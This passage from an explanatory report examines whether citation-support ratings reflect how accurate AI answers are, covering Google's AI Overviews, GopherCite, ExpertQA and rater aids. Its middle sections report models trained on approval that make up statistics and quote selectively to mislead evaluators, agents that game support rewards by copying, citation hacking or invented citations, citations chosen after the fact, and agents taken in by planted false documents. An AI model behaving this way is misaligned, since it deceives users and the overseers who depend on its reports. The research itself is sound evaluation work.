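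The gap between 91% and 39% arises partly because Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question, but judged support on everything in the overview. Suppose someone asks when the invented bridge opened, and an overview correctly answers 1931 but adds two unsourced details about the engineer. The overview counts as correct but not fully supported, and it would still count as correct if those details were false.

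Longer overviews are also less likely to be fully supported. Oumi found that 67% of individual claims were supported. If each claim had an independent 67% chance of support, 45% of overviews with two claims would be fully supported, but only 30% of those with three. To compare truth with support properly, an evaluator would have to judge both for each claim, or judge support only for the sentence that answers the question.

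Oumi compared the overviews only with the passages that Google's links highlighted. It acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text on the same pages, or sources that users never see. A claim could therefore count as unsupported even if the cited page supports it elsewhere. Oumi also left out overviews whose cited passages it could not locate, and these may have differed from the rest.

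Oumi checked its support judge by hand on a small sample of 25 accurate overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This does not show how the judge performed on inaccurate overviews, which matter most for estimating *x*. Other model judges have tended to overrate support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims with their citations, and in 85% of their disagreements with the model judge, the judge had rated a claim fully supported and the researchers had not. If Oumi's judge had the same tendency, the true share of fully supported overviews would be even lower.

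A Google spokesperson told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for (*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reprinted in the Miami Herald). The second objection has some merit, because SimpleQA's makers kept only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, and intended the test for models without internet access, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

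Oumi replied that Google prefers a fact-checked version of SimpleQA that Google built with about a quarter of the questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. This fairly answers the complaint about wrong answer keys. It does not address whether the questions are typical, since both versions draw on the same difficult collection. Errors in the answer key also don't affect the finding that a third of the claims lacked support, because Oumi checked the claims against the cited passages.

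Oumi has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes its platform and its HallOumi models in the same post that describes the study. It had not released the version of the judge it used, so outsiders could not check that judge, though they could repeat the searches with another one.

The Miami Herald article describes two kinds of error in Google's overviews that a support rating would treat differently. For the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member, but the overview said there was no record of his induction. Anyone comparing the overview with the page could see the mistake. For Bob Marley's home, the overview said it became a museum in 1987, but the right year is 1986. One of the three cited pages had no date, another was inexact, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years. A rater who saw only the sentence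 with 1987 would have accepted the answer.

### When raters judged support and truth for each claim

In *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) had experts judge both properties claim by claim, which avoids the mismatch in the AI Overviews analysis. They recruited 484 people from 32 fields, each with formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience. The experts wrote questions from their professional lives and then assessed six systems' answers to their own questions. The systems included GPT-4 without search, Bing Chat, and versions of GPT-4 that received search results.

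The experts judged how well the evidence supported each sentence and rated whether every word was correct, on a scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". They rated just over half of the claims definitely correct, and in many fields they rated more than 85% either definitely or probably correct. Complete support was less common, and about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked it. If medicine was among the fields where more than 85% of claims were rated correct, at least 20% of medical claims were rated correct but not completely supported (85 + 35 − 100).

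About 51% of medical claims also had evidence from sources that the experts did not consider fully reliable, which a support rate alone does not show.

The truth labels are less reliable than the number of experts suggests. Experts spent about 14 minutes on each answer, which contained 5.8 claims on average, or roughly 2.4 minutes per claim. In that time, they also had to judge relevance and source quality, and correct the text. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the lack of time may explain why the experts were so often unsure. The later recheck described above found mistakes even among the labels experts had been most certain about. The same expert judged both support and truth, so good evidence may have made a claim seem more likely to be correct.

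A study of questions in five languages gives the clearest picture of how often correct answers lack support. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, tested CORA, a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages in several languages and writes a short answer from them. Three raters judged whether each passage supported the answer, and the majority decided. Software checked separately whether the answer exactly matched a reference answer. These are the shares of answers that at least one of the retrieved passages supported:

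| Language | Answers that matched the reference | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 67.3% | 40.5% |
| Finnish | 80.4% | 39.6% |
| Japanese | 53.1% | 23.7% |
| Russian | 67.5% | 37.9% |
| Telugu | 93.1% | 19.2% |

Depending on the language, 7% to 47% of CORA's answers that matched the reference had no support in any passage the system was given. This surprised Muller and colleagues, because CORA was built to answer from those passages. They suggest that it sometimes used facts memorised in training.

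Support rates depended heavily on how much evidence was considered. When Muller and colleagues counted only the top-ranked passage, the share of matching answers with support fell to 22.4% in Japanese and 72.4% in Telugu. Sparrow's raters saw only one fragment per reply, so its support rate may also have left out correct replies.

Unlike the AI Overviews figures, these results show that support was somewhat related to truth. In every language, answers that matched the reference had support more often than those that did not. The difference was 74 points in Telugu but only 27 in Bengali. The real differences may be larger, because some answers that did not match the reference were correct but used different words or units.

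Raters' backgrounds also affected their ratings. CORA answered "50" when asked how many countries there are in the United States. English-speaking raters accepted a passage about the 50 states as support, but Telugu-speaking raters did not accept the translated version. Muller and colleagues suspect that people familiar with the United States read the question more loosely.

### Whether support ratings put systems in the right order

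Developers often need to know only which of two systems is more accurate. A support rating could be far from the truth rate and still show this if it is wrong by a similar amount for both systems.

The AI Overviews analysis is a counterexample. In October 2025, when the overviews used Gemini 2, 85% of them were correct and 63% of the correct ones were fully supported, so about 54% of all overviews were both. After the change to Gemini 3, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Someone who chose the version that more often gave correct, fully supported answers would have picked the less accurate one.

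The error changed because the overviews used their sources differently. The share of overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose 21 points, from about 31% to 52%, while accuracy rose only 6 points. Longer overviews, looser citations or more reliance on memorised facts could each have caused this, but the published figures do not show which did.

Across a wider range of systems, the two measures are only loosely related. Bohnet and colleagues had raters judge evidence support for answers from many question-answering systems and also counted how often each system's answers matched a reference. The two measures had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The reference answers may partly explain the weak correlation. Bohnet and colleagues warn that a question can have several good answers, so matching a fixed list may undercount correct ones,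 perhaps by different amounts for different systems.

The design of the systems in ExpertQA helps explain why the correlation is not higher. In some systems, GPT-4 wrote the answer without sources, and software looked for evidence afterwards. Changing where the software searched could change how well the evidence supported the answer, but not whether the answer was true. In others, GPT-4 received the search results first, so better evidence could also lead to better answers. When these systems used Google Search instead of a smaller, fixed collection of web pages, experts rated the sources as more reliable and the claims as more factual. Support and truth are more likely to be correlated in systems that write from the evidence than in those that add it afterwards.

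How often a system declines to answer can also distort a ranking. GPT-4 with the smaller collection declined to answer 38% of the questions, compared with 23% for the version with Google Search and almost none for the other systems. Malaviya and colleagues left those replies out. A system that answers only when it has found good evidence will have a higher support rate than one that attempts every question, even if it gives users fewer correct answers.

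Support and accuracy can also improve together when an agent reads its sources more carefully. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested seven configurations of language models with web search, which answered 85.8% to 95.4% of open questions correctly. When the models relied only on the short extracts in the search results, 6.4% of answers were out of date and 6.4% had a citation that misrepresented its source. When they opened a page and cited it, the rates were 1.3% and 2.3%. The models may have opened pages more often for certain kinds of question, so reading may not explain the whole difference. But careless reading is a plausible cause of both errors, and a support rating would detect it.

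Mistakes in attaching citations, such as a wrong reference number, may reveal little about whether an answer is accurate. In the audit of biomedical agents, Jeong found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, though one may still exist.

### When the ratings are too high or too low

The direction of the error differs between these studies because the balance between true but unsupported claims (*c*) and supported but false ones (*b*) varies so much. On TruthfulQA, *b* was at least 37%, so the rating greatly overstated accuracy. In the February analysis of AI Overviews, *c* was 52% and *b* was at most 9%, counting an overview as true when its main answer is correct. The rate of full support therefore understated accuracy by 43 to 52 percentage points.

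Support ratings are likely to overstate how often answers are true when the available pages repeat a misconception, or when raters see a joke, slogan or story without enough context to recognise it as one. These errors are therefore a particular problem with questions about common myths. They should be less common with ordinary questions that have well-documented answers, but neither the Sparrow nor the GopherCite study measured how common.

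Support ratings are more likely to understate how often answers are true when the model knows the answer without its sources, when raters see only a short extract, or when a whole answer fails because of one unsupported detail. These conditions matter more as models become more knowledgeable and write longer answers. A low support rate for a current agent is therefore weak evidence that its answers are false, though it means readers will struggle to check them.

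Support rates work best for ranking two systems when both answer the same questions at similar length, write from the same kind of sources and cite them in the same way. The difference between *c* and *b* should then be similar for both, and the system with the higher support rate is probably more accurate. A new model, search engine or citation style can break this pattern, as the change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 did, so the evaluator needs to fact-check a sample from each system before relying on the ranking.

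## Supported but false: unreliable sources, selective quotation and training on ratings

A rater can follow the instructions correctly and still mark a false claim as supported, because the quotation may not reveal the error. How often this happens also depends on how developers trained the agent. An agent rewarded when raters mark its claims as supported may learn to find better evidence or to make weak evidence look convincing.

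### How convincing evidence can mislead

The simplest reason a supported answer can be false is an error in its source, such as the misprint in the tourist leaflet that dates the invented bridge to 1913. Menick and colleagues argue that a list of approved websites would not solve this problem for GopherCite, because even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and no list could cover every subject. A second source helps only if it is independent, so a guidebook that copied the date from the leaflet would provide no further evidence for it.

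Selective quotation is harder to notice because the source may be accurate. Suppose an agent says a herbal supplement improves memory and accurately quotes a study of 40 students that found this, but three larger studies found no effect. A rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to object. Menick and colleagues suggest that a second agent could look for quotations against the claim, as in a debate.

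An agent can also present one side of a dispute as settled. If it says that a single poet composed the *Iliad* and quotes a scholar who thinks so, a rater may not know that other scholars disagree. Even if the claim is true, the reader ends up more certain than the evidence justifies.

Sometimes an agent answers from memory and then looks for a page that supports the answer. A correct answer produced this way can look exactly like one based on the page. But if the agent has learned a common misconception, it will probably find a page that repeats it. GopherCite's output format put the answer before the quotation, so the model chose each quotation to fit an answer it had already written. The search results were in its input from the start, though, so the answer could still have come from the quoted page.

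### True claims with nothing to quote

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and rate a true claim as unsupported. This happens with many negative claims, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Negative claims are more common than they seem, because words like "first" and "only" imply them. An agent could support the claim that the invented bridge was the county's first steel bridge by listing the older bridges with their materials and sources, but the rater would then have to check that the list is complete.

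Statistical claims have a similar problem when nobody has published the figure. For the claim about the word "foam" in Wikipedia's plant articles, an agent could supply the list of articles and the program that searched them, and a rater could rerun the program or check a sample by hand.

These are the signs that an evaluator could look for, with a question that would help to expose each problem:

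| Problem | Warning sign | Extra question |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong | The claim rests on one page, or on several with the same origin | Does a source that obtained the information independently agree? |
| The quotation is selective | A general claim rests on a single study or example | What did other studies of the same question find? |
| The view is disputed | The source argues for the claim, but the answer states it as fact | Do well-informed people disagree, and does the answer mention it? |
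| The agent added the citation afterwards | Often none in a single answer | Does the answer or citation change when someone alters the evidence? |
| A negative claim is true but unsupported | Words such as "no", "never", "first" or "only", with a relevant page that doesn't settle the matter | What complete list would someone have to check? |
| A statistical claim is true but unsupported | A share or count that no page gives | What data and calculation would produce this figure? |

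### Experiments with misleading sources

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how readily deep research agents accept a false source. For each of 100 research tasks, a language model invented a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. The documents imitated scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named institutions of high, medium or low authority as their source. The researchers checked the false conclusions by hand and kept only the 5,933 documents that five models with web search all classified as misleading.

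They added a few of these documents to the material available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each agent on three language models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than merely mentioning it.

Without a planted document, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did. Further documents made little difference, with a peak of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. A document's position in the search results hardly mattered either. Its timing, style and apparent authority mattered more:

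| Condition | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Added before the research began | 40.5% |
| Added during the research | 44.2% |
| Added just before the agent wrote the report | 85.5% |
| Scientific paper | 61.0% |
| Blog | 53.0% |
| News article | 44.0% |
| Social media post | 37.5% |
| High-authority institution | 61.0% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% |

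Documents that arrived late probably did the most damage because no research followed that could displace them. A rater who compared one of these reports with the planted document would probably mark the false conclusion as supported. Judging sources by whether they look scholarly would not help much, since imitation papers misled the agents most often.

All three of the agents' underlying models were among the five that had classified every document as misleading when their only task was to check it. This suggests that the agents went wrong mainly because they did not check their sources during the research.

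The 54.7% figure does not measure how often ordinary reports reach false conclusions, because the researchers made sure that a relevant falsehood was available. Some of the false conclusions were about studies or events that never happened. These are hard to refute, because there is unlikely to be a page saying that an invented study does not exist.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The rate was only 8% when the source was a low-authority institution. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents directly, which may have led it to give them more weight.

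Zhu and colleagues also tested two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to corroborate important claims, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without a defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the language model. The instruction reduced this to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent to between 20% and 58%. Using both worked best for two models, but with the third, 62% of reports adopted the false conclusion, more than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation.

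In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), Wan, Wu and colleagues tested language models on evidence designed to be hard to disprove. They altered real news stories to create 4,800 false claims. A model then wrote evidence for each claim and revised the evidence until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. Seven models rated their belief in the claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with the revised evidence.

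Across all models, the belief scores rose by 93% on average. This is the relative increase in the score, not the share of false claims that the models accepted. The increase is not necessarily a mistake, because it is reasonable for a model that can't look anything up to believe a claim more after reading apparently good evidence. But in 29% of cases, the evidence also turned cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, into riskier advice.

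Human raters would probably have had trouble too, since experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. Wan and colleagues found that the models were less easily persuaded when another model first analysed the possible purpose of the evidence. An evaluator could similarly ask who wrote a source and what they stood to gain.

### Whether the agent used the page it cites

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the cited document supports the statement and influenced the model to make it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers using documents it has retrieved. As with explanations, raters can't judge faithfulness from the text alone.

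Wallat and colleagues therefore tested whether irrelevant changes could move a citation. They gave Command R+, a model Cohere designed for this kind of task, a question and five passages. They then added a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a faithful model should not cite the altered passage for it.

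Command R+ did so in 12% of cases when the altered passage was random, in 57% when the passage was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often generates an answer first and then selects a passage with matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

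This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, it cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. With the added words, the rate fell to 79% to 90%, so this high rate is not evidence that the words caused the citations.

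The control does not explain the 57% rate that Wallat and colleagues found for relevant passages the model had not cited before, because the rate for those passages without added words is zero by design. The two models may behave differently, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared.

Neither experiment directly observes whether a model used a page. A citation that moves after someone alters the passages could have been faithful before the change. But if a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a page, evaluators should not assume that citations show where answers came from. The support rate may then mostly measure how well an agent finds pages that support its answers.

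Rewarding correct answers does not seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two cited altered passages about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The experiment was probably large enough to detect a change of seven percentage points or more. These are all small models, and larger ones may differ.

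Developers can also reward faithfulness more directly. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a training method that alters the cited evidence and measures how much this changes the model's judgement of whether the evidence is helpful. If the judgement does not change, it probably did not depend on what the evidence said.

### Choosing answers by their predicted rating

The support rate becomes harder to interpret once developers train an agent to raise it. As before, let *b* be the share of claims that are supported but false, and *c* the share that are true but not supported. Then:

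share supported = share true − *c* + *b*

Training can therefore raise the support rate in three ways. The agent can make more true claims, which makes its answers more accurate. It can find evidence for true claims that previously lacked it (lowering *c*), which makes the answers easier to check. It can also find convincing evidence for false claims (raising *b*), which makes the answers more misleading. The support rate alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

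Menick and colleagues first trained GopherCite to imitate answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, then trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of rated answers. The reward model learned to predict which answer in a pair raters would prefer, and whether they would mark an answer as supported and plausible. Its input included the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page, because raters did not see the rest either. It therefore could not penalise a quotation for misrepresenting its page.

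The researchers used its scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent itself, and to select the best of up to 64 answers that the agent wrote from different search results. These are the shares of answers that raters found supported and plausible:

| Questions | Agent | First answer | Highest-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Without reinforcement learning | 50.4% | 80.0% (of 64) |
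| Short factual questions | With reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (of 64) |
| Questions needing an explanation | Without reinforcement learning | 36.4% | 57.9% (of 64) |
| Questions needing an explanation | With reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (of 16) |

On short questions, selection alone raised the rate from 50.4% to 80.0% without adding to the agent's knowledge. Many of the rejected answers were probably wrong, since good evidence is usually easier to find for a true answer than for a false one. But Menick and colleagues did not fact-check the answers to these questions before and after selection, so nobody knows how much of the gain was in accuracy.

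Selection also gives rare errors more chances to appear. Suppose 2% of an agent's answers to a certain question are false but come with a quotation that looks perfect. If the answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one such answer is 28% among 16 answers (1 − 0.98¹⁶) and 73% among 64. The false answer will be selected if none of the true ones has a quotation that looks as good.

Supported answers are most likely to be false when the truth is hard to quote, as with the question about Red Bull. Menick and colleagues warn that their format encourages raters to accept such false answers as supported. The reward model learns from raters' judgements, so it can learn the same mistake. Most of GopherCite's supported answers on TruthfulQA were false, and the researchers had selected each answer from 16 candidates.

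### Training a model to convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which GopherCite also received. They used two small models that are now old. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

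One of the two reward models tried for the stories was based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 evaluators who judged answers about the stories had three minutes for each and could consult the text. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could run them. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

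| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were correct barely more often than before training, so the higher approval rates were misleading. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

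Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more persuasively. When it wrongly argued that open-access publishing would earn publishers more money, it made up statistics about economic benefits, which an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out passages from the story that seemed to favour a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' answers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

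*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the experiment's code. During training, the software cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its typical length. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story. The model being trained could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could score little except how convincing the argument sounded.

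When they repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the full story. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. The original paper does not mention this.

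The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such a large effect. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A model that is right 72% of the time gives fewer wrong answers, but the wrong answers could still be more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive is stronger when the reward model lacks the information needed to spot an error, as GopherCite's did whenever the rest of the page contradicted the quotation.

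### Rewarding agents for citations

Newer deep research agents often get their rewards from a model judge that rates how well a citation supports a claim. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a claim scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim scores 1 if the judge classifies it as needing no citation. The reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same three levels, but its judge receives only an extract from the cited document. The judge's instructions describe a fully supported statement as "almost identical" to the extract, which favours copying. Neither citation reward depends on whether the source is right.

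Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, showed what can happen when support is the only reward. They scored each answer by the share of its sentences that a model judge found supported by the retrieved passages. Copied sentences nearly always pass, whereas the sentences that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often. If a share *r* of the sentences is copied, the reward is:

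reward = support rate of own sentences + *r* × (support rate of copied sentences − support rate of own sentences)

Suppose 80% of the sentences a model writes itself are supported, and 95% of the sentences it copies are. If it copies 70% of its sentences instead of 40%, the reward rises from 86% to 90.5%, although the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

This is how Qwen3.5-9B performed before training and after three kinds of training:

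| Training | Sentences supported | Words per answer | Answers that decline the question | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

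Rewarding support made almost every sentence supported, but the share of words copied from the passages rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and far fewer answers matched the references. Answers of 14 words can't include as many of the expected facts, so much of the drop in matches may come from omissions rather than false claims. An evaluator who looked only at the support rate would have concluded that the model had improved. The two penalties reduced copying, but the model declined more questions and wrote more sentences with almost no information, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

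Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to supported sentences that the model had written itself and added something beyond the question. They also rewarded each sentence separately, so copied sentences earned no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five sets of questions, the unsupported share of the models' own sentences typically fell by 38% with this training, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. They used different model judges for training and evaluation, so the gains don't merely come from fitting the judge used in training. Human annotators also found fewer unsupported sentences.

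An agent can also raise its reward by citing everything it finds, since some of it may support the claim. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and counters it with a penalty for irrelevant citations.

If nobody opens the sources, a chatbot can even invent them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and please users. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations was 4.8% for the base models and 56.7% for the trained ones. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

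Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model using only surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It rated the trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations. Rewarding answers by such a standard would therefore encourage invented citations. But the study did not change the rewards during training, so it can't show that rewards caused the problem. Naboulsi acknowledges that the trained models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

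In real preference data, whether people favour answers with more citations depends on who gives the ratings. Users in *Search Arena* favoured more citations, but the researchers whose choices Hou and colleagues analysed slightly favoured fewer. Skywork, a purpose-built reward model, penalised extra citations more strongly. Its chance of choosing an answer fell by 12.8 percentage points when that answer had more citations than its rival by a typical amount.

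### When training on support may improve accuracy

Training on support could also make answers more accurate, because a model that has to show evidence may drop claims it finds no evidence for. Sparrow's answers were more often true than those of a model that never searched, but this comparison can't separate the effect of training on ratings from that of searching. The rise from 49% to 72% reported by Chandna and colleagues is clearer evidence that training on human preferences can improve accuracy, although their reward model did not specifically measure support.

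Several recent methods reward both support and correct answers. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that rewarding only correct final answers lets agents take shortcuts and invent facts. Its method also rewards agents for finding the facts that lead to the answer and supporting them with citations, and it reports that this produces better agents. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives citations a weight of 3 and the outcome (a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal) a weight of 2. *Proof-of-Use* starts by rewarding answers that match the evidence and gradually shifts the reward towards correct answers.

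These methods need training questions with known answers, which are easier to get when the questions are short and factual than when they call for long research reports. When developers can reward only support, a higher support rate after training is weak evidence that accuracy improved. To find out whether it did, they could fact-check a sample of answers to the same questions from before and after training.

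## Helping raters judge what they cannot check alone

A quotation that makes an answer look well supported often convinces raters because they see no other evidence. In discussing Sparrow's future, Glaese and colleagues suggest that other dialogue agents could bring further sources, point out mistakes or argue against the answer. They expect this to matter most when the judgement is subtle or an agent has quoted a source out of context.

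Sparrow's developers illustrate the idea with a discussion among themselves about whether Sparrow had replied well to a user who wanted help finding a boyfriend. One developer objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A second pointed out that it had not, and thought the reply was good. Another then noticed that Sparrow had called itself "clearly not a male" without making clear that a program has no gender. If capable agents could make such corrections, the rater would only have to weigh objections rather than think of them.

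### Four kinds of help

Researchers have tested four main kinds of help:

| Help | What the rater sees besides the claim | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | Extracts from a search, without a verdict | Reads them and works out whether the claim is true |
| Explanation | A model's verdict and its reasons | Decides whether the reasons hold up |
| Critique | A model's objections to the answer | Checks whether the objections are correct and serious |
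| Debate | Two models' arguments for opposite answers, often with quotations | Decides which side has the better evidence, sometimes after asking questions |

Suppose a driver asks whether a 20-tonne lorry can cross the invented bridge. The agent answers yes and quotes the county's inspection report: "The main span can carry vehicles of up to 40 tonnes." A careful rater will mark the answer as supported because the quotation is genuine, the source is good, and 20 is less than 40.

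In a debate, a second model with access to the whole report argues for "no" and quotes the next paragraph: "The eastern ramp has corroded. No vehicle over 7.5 tonnes may use it until the county completes repairs." The lorry can't reach the span, so the answer is wrong. The first model could reply that the county has finished the repairs, but it would need a document to quote. If software checks that every quotation appears in its source, neither model can invent one. The rater can reach the right verdict without reading the report or knowing anything about bridges.

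This works only if the paragraph exists and the opponent finds it. For example, reading the rest of the tourist leaflet would not expose its misprint. The opponent would have to quote the town archive, and the rater would have to decide which source to trust.

### Passages compared with explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. A third saw the claims with an explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

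People judged 59% of the claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. The explanation took them about one minute per claim and the passages two and a half, so explanations seem the better choice. But the results look different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
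| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both "true" and "false" | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong.

These figures also show how good a model has to be before its explanations are more useful than passages. If the model is right on a share *a* of the claims, then:

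accuracy with explanations = 0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*)

accuracy with passages = 0.79*a* + 0.54(1 − *a*)

Passages and explanations do equally well when *a* is about 70%, and explanations do better above that. This threshold is rough because each group had only 16 people. Even above it, evaluators have a reason to prefer passages. Raters who follow a model's explanations repeat its mistakes, so if the same model wrote the answers, they will tend to approve false claims that the model wrongly judges to be true. The estimate of how often its answers are true will then be too high.

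Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced this problem but made correct verdicts harder to recognise. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia as ranking him third when it argued for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when it argued against it. Some people believed the wrong argument, and they could not look up his rank because they had no passages to read.

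Newer results are more encouraging about explanations, at least when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

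Participants used correct verdicts 73% of the time and incorrect ones 36% of the time, with no clear difference between the groups. The explanations may have done no detectable harm because participants could read the documents. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on source links only 22% to 28% of the time. Explanations seemed to replace some of this reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

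The study can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Its participants could also avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research, while those in the 2023 experiment had to choose "true" or "false". Reading the documents also didn't ensure that participants judged them well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

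### Which parts of an AI fact-check help

Google DeepMind later tested such help on a task like the one evaluators face. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, and individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time.

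The checker produced up to 50 verdicts per sentence, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Only the search results with the selected quotations clearly improved on this, at 73.3%. When the checker's hidden verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they did not lower accuracy (61.5% without them and 64.0% with them).

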